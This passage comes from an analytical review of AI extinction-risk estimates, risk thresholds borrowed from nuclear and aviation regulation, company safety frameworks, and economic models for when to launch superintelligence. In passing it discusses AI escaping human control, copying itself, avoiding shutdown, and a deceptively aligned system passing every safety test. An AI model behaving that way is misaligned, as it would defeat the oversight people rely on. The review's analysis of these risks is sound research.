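Dependence can also work in the other direction, when the failure of one protection makes a later one more likely to succeed. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then overstate the chance that both fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a powerful system in 2030 that would destroy a small city if a safety technology didn't stop it. Since the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. If the safety technology had failed, the shock might have led to a ban.

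### A reply in *Philosophy of AI*

Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, a reply published in the same journal as the survival stories, disputes only the challenge to the alignment story. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will work for some people against others and so come into serious conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation-states do this too, and that showing they will destroy humanity would require describing a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the people in charge of them. He finds no comparable mechanism in Cappelen and colleagues' paper. He also says that the usefulness of power does not show that an AI would pursue it to the point of destroying people.

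He also examines their evidence that current training methods are inadequate. They criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, and cite a collection of alignment failures compiled by Google DeepMind. Half of the examples are older than the method. One of the failures in a study they cite is a model asking the user an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

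If Svarc is right, giving alignment a 90% chance remains reasonable. With even odds on the other three stories, the risk then falls from about 6% to 1.25%, well below the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues consider a sensible minimum. Svarc claims only that Cappelen and colleagues haven't ruled out the 90% figure. But 90% is hard to achieve over their time frame. If a hundred generations of extremely powerful AI follow one another over the millennia, each would need about a 99.9% chance of being safe for all of them to have a 90% chance of being safe.

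### What people estimate

People usually give their estimates in interviews or posts, without any calculation. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Axios reports that Amodei said in 2025 there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

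Surveys ask everyone the same question, so their results are easier to compare. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The institute also held a months-long tournament in 2022 that paid participants for persuading one another.

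| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 researchers | Dec 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
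| AI Impacts survey, 1,321 answers to this question | 2023 | Same | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Institute's expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Institute's expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | Same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
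| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Apart from Hubinger's, the table contains three figures of 10%, each with a different meaning. Hinton was estimating the chance that everyone would die within ten years. The surveyed researchers could count disempowerment and had no deadline, while the institute's panel assumed rapid progress and a catastrophe that most people might survive. Newspapers can mix up such details. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period correctly in the article, but the summary at the top changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", shortening it by more than half.

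Between 2023 and 2024, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey doubled, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers are very worried. Combining three versions of the question, Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance. All the researchers answered before the hacks of 2026.

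Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite non-response as a serious flaw. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published account of the 2023 round, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is mildly reassuring, but researchers who find the subject silly may have ignored the invitation whatever group they belonged to. The answers can also shift by decades with the wording of the question, so they can't be very firm. In the latest round, researchers said 2042 when asked when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2098 when asked when machines could do every *occupation*.

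Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, though the wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart.

The institute's panel was the only one of these groups to estimate the risk separately for slow and rapid progress. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of that size by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Experts who agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be can therefore give estimates that differ fivefold because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

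Estimates of smaller disasters are higher, but no more consistent. The median expert on the panel saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10%. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. The risks surely overlap, but the two groups still seem to expect rather different futures.

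### Why experts disagree

The 2022 tournament changed few minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. When people with the same evidence still disagree this much, it is useful to know whether they disagree about facts, predictions or values.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement among experts. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. This doesn't prove that learning the concepts makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them.

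Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified where the arguments first diverged. About 40% of these disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

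Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and they often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can also disagree about how large a chance of it is worth taking. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that researchers reached a similar conclusion by a very different method, bringing opponents together for months of discussion.

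The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery, was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would show that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by roughly one point.

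The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how quickly AI would change the world.

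## Risk limits in other industries and in AI

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is may still agree on what probability would be too high. Regulators of nuclear power stations and aircraft set such limits in advance, and demand improvements if the estimated risk is above them. Several researchers want similar limits for AI. Many published estimates of the risk from AI are far above the limits used in these industries, though the comparison has several weaknesses.

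### Unacceptable, tolerable and acceptable

In his 1986 report on a planned nuclear power station, Sizewell B, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. HSE did so in 1988 and published a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992. HSE first asks whether a risk is so great, or the outcome so bad, that the regulator must refuse it. If not, it asks whether the risk is so small that no further precaution is necessary. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

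A "tolerable" risk is one that people put up with for some benefit, while expecting someone to keep it under control and reduce it further where possible. Calling a risk tolerable is a weaker endorsement than calling it "acceptable", which means that people are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British nuclear sites, has set figures for these zones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that ONR considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* are mostly guidance, so these figures are not hard legal limits. For comparison, HSE put the yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at 1 in a million, and of being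 killed by lightning at 1 in 10 million. Over 5,000 people a year died on British roads, roughly 1 in 11,000 of the population.

As an example of the middle zone, suppose that 10,000 people near a plant each have a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. On average, accidents there kill one of them every five years. A new cooling system would halve the risk for the plant's remaining 30 years and so prevent three deaths. If the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £6 million. The operator can refuse to install the system only if the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, as £600 million would be. It must install the system if it costs £5 million, and probably even if it costs £10 million.

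The courts have given little guidance on where to draw that line. HSE relies mainly on *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should get. Critics complain that the ALARP principle is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation, but it has spread widely, and HSE extended its own scheme beyond nuclear power. Commenters on a draft of HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, who presumably weren't considering superintelligence, accepted the approach as universally applicable.

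### Stricter limits for larger accidents

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between a plant that might kill one neighbour at a time and a plant that might kill a thousand at once. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill groups of people. They often draw these limits as a curve on an F/N diagram, which has the number of deaths, *N*, along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many, *F*, up the side. The curve slopes downwards because regulators require larger accidents to be rarer.

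The steepness of the slope shows how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than many small ones. If an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, the expected number of deaths is the same everywhere on the curve. The Dutch nuclear industry goes further. According to Koessler and colleagues, its limit for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{N^2} \text{ per year}$$

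This allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years, one with a hundred deaths once in 10 million years, and one with a thousand deaths once in a billion years. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold. (Koessler and colleagues call this an exponential decrease, but it is quadratic.)

Regulators set very different limits on the risk of large accidents. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission considered a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths unacceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office puts the unacceptable level at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Some of the difference may come from what each limit covers, since a narrower category should have a lower limit. For example, American rocket launches used to have separate limits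 of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum. But scope alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 100,000, so anyone who says that AI should meet "the standard of other industries" has to specify which industry.

### A 10% chance by nuclear standards

Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone comes to about 1% a year if it is taken as exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade. That is roughly 100 times the level ONR considers unacceptable and 10,000 times the level it considers broadly acceptable. HSE's table of everyday dangers lists a yearly risk of 1 in 100 for someone who goes solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend. If Hubinger is right, everyone on Earth faces that risk, including people who avoid dangerous activities.

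Koessler and colleagues cite guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A year has about 8,770 hours, so a risk of 1% a year is about 1.1 in a million per hour, or 1,100 times the aviation limit.

For readers who doubt Hubinger's figure, the table repeats the calculation with estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and its adversarial collaboration. It spreads each estimate evenly over the roughly 77 years to 2100.

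| Estimate | Average chance per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | About 100 times higher | About 10,000 times higher |
| Worried group, 20% by 2100 | 1 in 350 | 29 times higher | 2,900 times higher |
| AI experts in the tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,500 | 4 times higher | 400 times higher |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Half as high | About 50 times higher |
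| Sceptical group, 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 | One-sixth as high | 16 times higher |

By the standards of British nuclear power, even the sceptics' estimate is too high to be broadly acceptable. It falls in the ALARP zone, where an operator has to take every precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. By this standard, someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is absurd can still be committed to quite a lot of safety work. But very small estimates may be too imprecise to support this conclusion. A sceptic who says 0.12% may only mean "very unlikely" and could just as easily have said 0.001%, which is well inside the broadly acceptable zone.

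### Why the comparison is imperfect

The nuclear limits cover one person's risk of death. Extinction would kill that person too, so the comparison is fair for individual risk, but it makes AI look safer than it should because it leaves out the other eight billion people. Limits for large accidents would be much stricter. Extending the Dutch formula to all of humanity gives a permitted probability of about 1 in 60 billion trillion per year. Nobody could estimate a probability that small, and the risk from asteroids is much greater. The Dutch regulators had reactor accidents in mind, and their formula stops being useful at death tolls far below extinction.

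Another flaw in the comparison makes AI look more dangerous. ONR's limit applies to a single plant, whereas Hubinger's 1% a year covers all the AI in the world. If ten companies contributed equally to that risk, each would be at about ten times the upper limit rather than a hundred.

Spreading the risk evenly over the years may also be misleading. A nuclear plant poses a similar danger each year, but much of the danger from AI might come at one point, such as when somebody first builds a superintelligence. Comparing totals may then be fairer. A plant that ran for 40 years at ONR's upper limit would give a neighbour a 0.4% chance of being killed, and a 10% risk from AI is 25 times as high.

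Accidents in regulated industries also recur, so regulators can learn when a limit or an estimate was wrong. Extinction could happen only once, which is an argument for a wider safety margin, but it means nobody could use the accident record to check whether a company had met the limit.

Engineering estimates and estimates of AI risk are made in very different ways. Engineers can test parts and combine the results. For example, two independent systems that each fail once in about 30,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Hubinger's 10% is one person's judgement, and the reasons for doubting such estimates all apply to it. Someone who believes the estimate and thinks the nuclear limit is about right needs a reason to accept so much more risk from AI, and the size of the possible benefits might be one. But comparing the estimate with an engineering limit doesn't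 show that AI is 100 times too dangerous.

### Limits proposed for AI

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, as suggesting that an acceptable chance of extinction would be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He based this range on the limit for a nuclear meltdown, which he put at 1 in 10 million a year.

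Russell presumably means a probability per year, as with the meltdown. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 million would give each person a tenth of HSE's figure for being killed by lightning, and the expected number of deaths worldwide would be 80 a year. This limit is lenient by the logic of the F/N curves, though it sounds very strict. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, yet Russell asks for a probability only 10 to 100 times lower than for a meltdown.

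Russell's figures for how far AI exceeds the limit are inconsistent. In the 2025 article he says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Under his own limits, that implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000, far below the company heads' estimates he usually cites. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", which fits a limit of 1 in 100 million and a risk of 10% to 50%. His nuclear comparison varies too. The journalist Tanit Koch reports him using 1 in a million a year for a meltdown. These differences don't change his conclusion much, because even the smallest multiple would put AI far above the limit.

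It is harder to see how a company could show that it had met such a limit. If testers ran a trial 300 million times without a failure, they could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 100 million per trial. But they would need a trial that realistically reproduced a superintelligence's opportunity to take over, and a system that couldn't tell it was being tested. If either was missing, the company would have to rely on theoretical arguments about the system, and no one yet has arguments strong enough to show that the limit has been met.

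Russell would probably say that this is a reason not to release the system. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares merely slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that developers can pass only by showing that their system has the necessary safety properties, as manufacturers must for aeroplanes and medicines. The position is coherent, but for now it would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which anyone who supports the number should be prepared to defend.

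The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed a "Compton constant", named after Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could set off a runaway fusion reaction. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* says that in a 1959 interview Compton recalled approving the test after calculating the odds of such a reaction to be "slightly less" than one in three million.

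The Compton constant is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark asks companies to calculate it but doesn't set a limit they have to meet, so a company that calculated 30% could publish the result and continue as before. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and a result, this would create political pressure to act. According to PC Gamer, his own calculation gave about 90% for a highly advanced AI.

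Compton's one in three million could also serve as a limit. It covers a single decision, and it equals the total risk from about 33 years at Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, so the two are closer than they look. But it is an odd precedent, because Compton and his colleagues both made the estimate and judged it low enough.

### Risk, capability and compute

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest a way to use risk limits without relying entirely on estimates that few people trust. They distinguish three measures that a regulator or company could base a threshold on.

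A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The amount is easy to measure and can even be forecast before training, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do or how people will use it. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out models that need a closer look.

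A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a novice usable instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers can test for this before release. But the danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they have access to the model, and how well society is prepared.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For instance, a company might decide that releasing a model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but a risk threshold is the hardest of the three to check.

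Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for risk thresholds. Companies could measure the risks from hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, so they wouldn't accidentally be strict about one and lax about the other. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. The limit also obliges the company to act on the estimate, but lets it choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

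Their main argument against risk limits is that the risk estimates are too unreliable. Developers have few past incidents to learn from, don't understand well why AI systems fail, and lack the intelligence governments hold about who might misuse them. AI also has so many uses that a regulator would have to decide which consequences a developer should answer for. And people would have to agree on hard moral questions, such as how much weight to give future generations.

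A strict limit also tempts companies to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an estimate among several assessors, so that one person judges whether terrorists could obtain a pathogen, another whether they could grow it, and so on. No single assessor could then easily push the total under the limit. However, somebody has to multiply the answers, which gives the wrong result if the steps depend on each other.

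They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. The link between the two is a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm. Take the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and suppose that 20 groups a year would ask the model for help with a biological attack:

- A model that only repeats textbooks raises each group's chance of success by 1 in a million. Together that is 1 in 50,000, which is under the limit.
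- A model that can work out why an experiment failed raises each group's chance by 1 in 10,000. Together that is 1 in 500, which is 20 times over the limit.

The ability to correct failed experiments would then be the capability threshold, and the company could release a model with this ability only if safeguards would stop at least 19 of the 20 groups. Testers would only have to check whether each new model could do the troubleshooting and whether the safeguards worked, rather than estimate the probability of an attack each time.

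This seems the most practical proposal so far, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If 200 groups would ask for help rather than 20, the safeguards have to be ten times better, and nobody could tell this from the test results. The method also suits misuse better than misaligned AI, for which nobody knows how to count the attempts. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, and say that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions without determining them, but could play a larger part if estimates improve.

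### What companies have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, and they chose capabilities far more often. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that thresholds for advanced AI still mostly use capability as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

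Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For the loss of control over AI, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than actual safeguards.

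The low totals partly reflect the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from a scheme that one of them had helped develop. They also scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. But the finding about risk tolerance does not depend on the scoring. None of the twelve companies appears to have published a probability of catastrophe that it would accept.

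The EU hasn't set a level of acceptable risk for AI and leaves that choice to companies. They can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing systemic risks. The Code asks them to define tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do, and they can add estimates of risk. They must also justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable.

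OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how a capability threshold works in practice. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organizations, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Reaching the threshold led to extra safeguards, as intended, but outsiders still don't know what remaining chance of a disastrous attack OpenAI considers low enough.

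Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So the risk Anthropic will accept now depends partly on how close its rivals are, although it later chose to delay training its next model.

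Other companies also judge their risks by comparison with competitors. They consider "marginal risk", which is how much danger a model adds to some baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, if the increase is stated in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if the baseline includes rival models, it rises with every release. Ten successive releases that each raised the existing risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6, and every company could truthfully say it had added only a little.

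A company also has little reason to be the first to publish a numerical risk limit. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, rather than just "acceptable", would give regulators something definite to test.

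## Weighing catastrophe against benefits, for present and future people

Regulators allow a nuclear power station to endanger its neighbours slightly because it produces electricity. Superintelligence might bring much larger benefits, such as cures for most diseases, so someone could believe Hubinger's 10% and still want companies to build it. How much risk the benefits could justify depends partly on whose interests count. People alive now might gain centuries of life from superintelligence, but if it caused extinction, future generations would never exist.

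### Now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the effects on people who are already alive. This is a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease certainly will. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

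His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Let *E*₀ be the years people can expect to live without it, *E*₁ the years they can expect if the launch succeeds, and *p* the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × *E*₁ is greater than *E*₀, which means

$$p < 1 - \frac{E_0}{E_1}$$

Bostrom sets *E*₀ at 40 years, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For *E*₁ he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, so the limit on *p* is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

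The limit is so high because even a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years gives 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. If superintelligence would extend those 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. But the limit stays high even for someone who doubts that ageing can be cured. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of bringing people 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, their expected remaining life would be 176 years, and the limit would be 77%.

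The heading on the paper's tables of these limits, "Acceptable AI-risk", is unfortunate because Bostrom doesn't argue that anyone should accept a 97% risk. The calculation shows only when launching would raise existing people's life expectancy. It leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer, people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, the different interests of the old and the young, and everyone not yet born. He says that even his fuller models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

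### When to launch

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Before the launch, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year (1 in 40). After a successful launch, the chance is 1 in 1,400. Waiting makes sense as long as safety research adds more expected years than ordinary deaths take away. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

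$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The table gives the best waiting times according to this formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
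| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when the risk starts high and research lowers it fairly slowly. Waiting achieves little if research barely lowers the risk, and people don't have to wait long if it works quickly.

People who follow this formula still accept a large risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they launch after almost nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Their life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 if they launch at once. Waiting 50 years would bring the risk below 4%, but life expectancy would be only 414 years, because about 71% of them would die before the launch.

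Bostrom then adds complications, none of which extends the best wait from years to centuries. In the same example, if people care 3% less about each later year, the best wait rises from nine years to 15, because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait drops to about six years. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before, the wait goes back up to about nine.

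A more elaborate model separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress slows once they have solved the easier problems. The best pause in this model is often a few months or a few years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before putting it into wide use.

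In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe also has a 20% chance of failing each test, and one with a 95% chance fails almost every time. Under these assumptions, people should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which works better than choosing a date in advance. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail in proportion to how dangerous they are, and a deceptively aligned system might pass every test.

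Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early, move the work to less careful countries or military programmes, or become permanent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines what happens when a single laboratory pauses and later resumes the same path. The danger from each new advance stops during the pause, but the danger of staying at the current level continues. If safety research makes no progress during that time, the pause only adds to the total danger.

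### Objections to Bostrom's models

Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper shocked people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He thinks its focus on existing people lets Bostrom argue for speed and, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. This criticism is a little unfair, since the subtitle mentions "Existing People" and the restriction appears at the start. But Bostrom often states the surgery comparison as if it applied to the decision as a whole, and a hurried policymaker could easily miss the restriction.

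Häggström's better objection is that existing people care about more than their own remaining years. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that the paper does not discuss whether the people affected have consented to the risk.

Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This account leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue. Even a modest wish of this kind makes a large difference. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, they would wait about 22 years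 instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

A footnote in the paper shows the same problem. Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A coin toss that kills everybody on tails is then exactly as bad as a launch that is certain to kill half of humanity. Most people would call the launch a monstrous crime, but it is better in one respect, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Someone who cares at all about what happens after the present generation should therefore consider the coin toss worse.

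The models also overestimate how many people would die during a short delay. They assume that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population per year. (The rate would rise as the people alive today grew older.) The lower rate can change the best time to launch. For example, if a launch has a 20% risk that falls by 5% a year, the risk drops by one percentage point in the first year. With 2.5% of people dying each year, a delay has to cut the risk by almost two percentage points a year to be worthwhile, so launching now is better under Bostrom's formula. With 0.8%, a cut of about half a percentage point a year is enough, and waiting several years is better.

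Comparing now with never makes superintelligence look like the only route to longer lives. Bostrom accepts that ordinary medical progress could change the answer a lot. He says launching in 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, since most of them would still be alive. Failure could also be worse than death, for example if survivors lived in permanent captivity, and that possibility would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

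Even if only existing people count, their interests differ. Someone of 85 may not live to see a launch in ten years, while a healthy child can wait. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier date. But someone who thinks that years beyond about seventy add little value should want a much later launch, because an early one would risk young people's normal lifespans to gain those extra years. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive now mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

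### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. He finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and often measure it with a number, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling, and every doubling halves the remaining gap to it.

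In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. Another year of AI is worth it as long as the growth exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. At first, the growth is worth 10% of a year's consumption, while the expected loss from the risk is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten times their yearly consumption.

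At γ = 1, people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. At γ = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should not use the AI at all, even at γ = 1, because the first year's risk would already be as bad as losing 12% of consumption.

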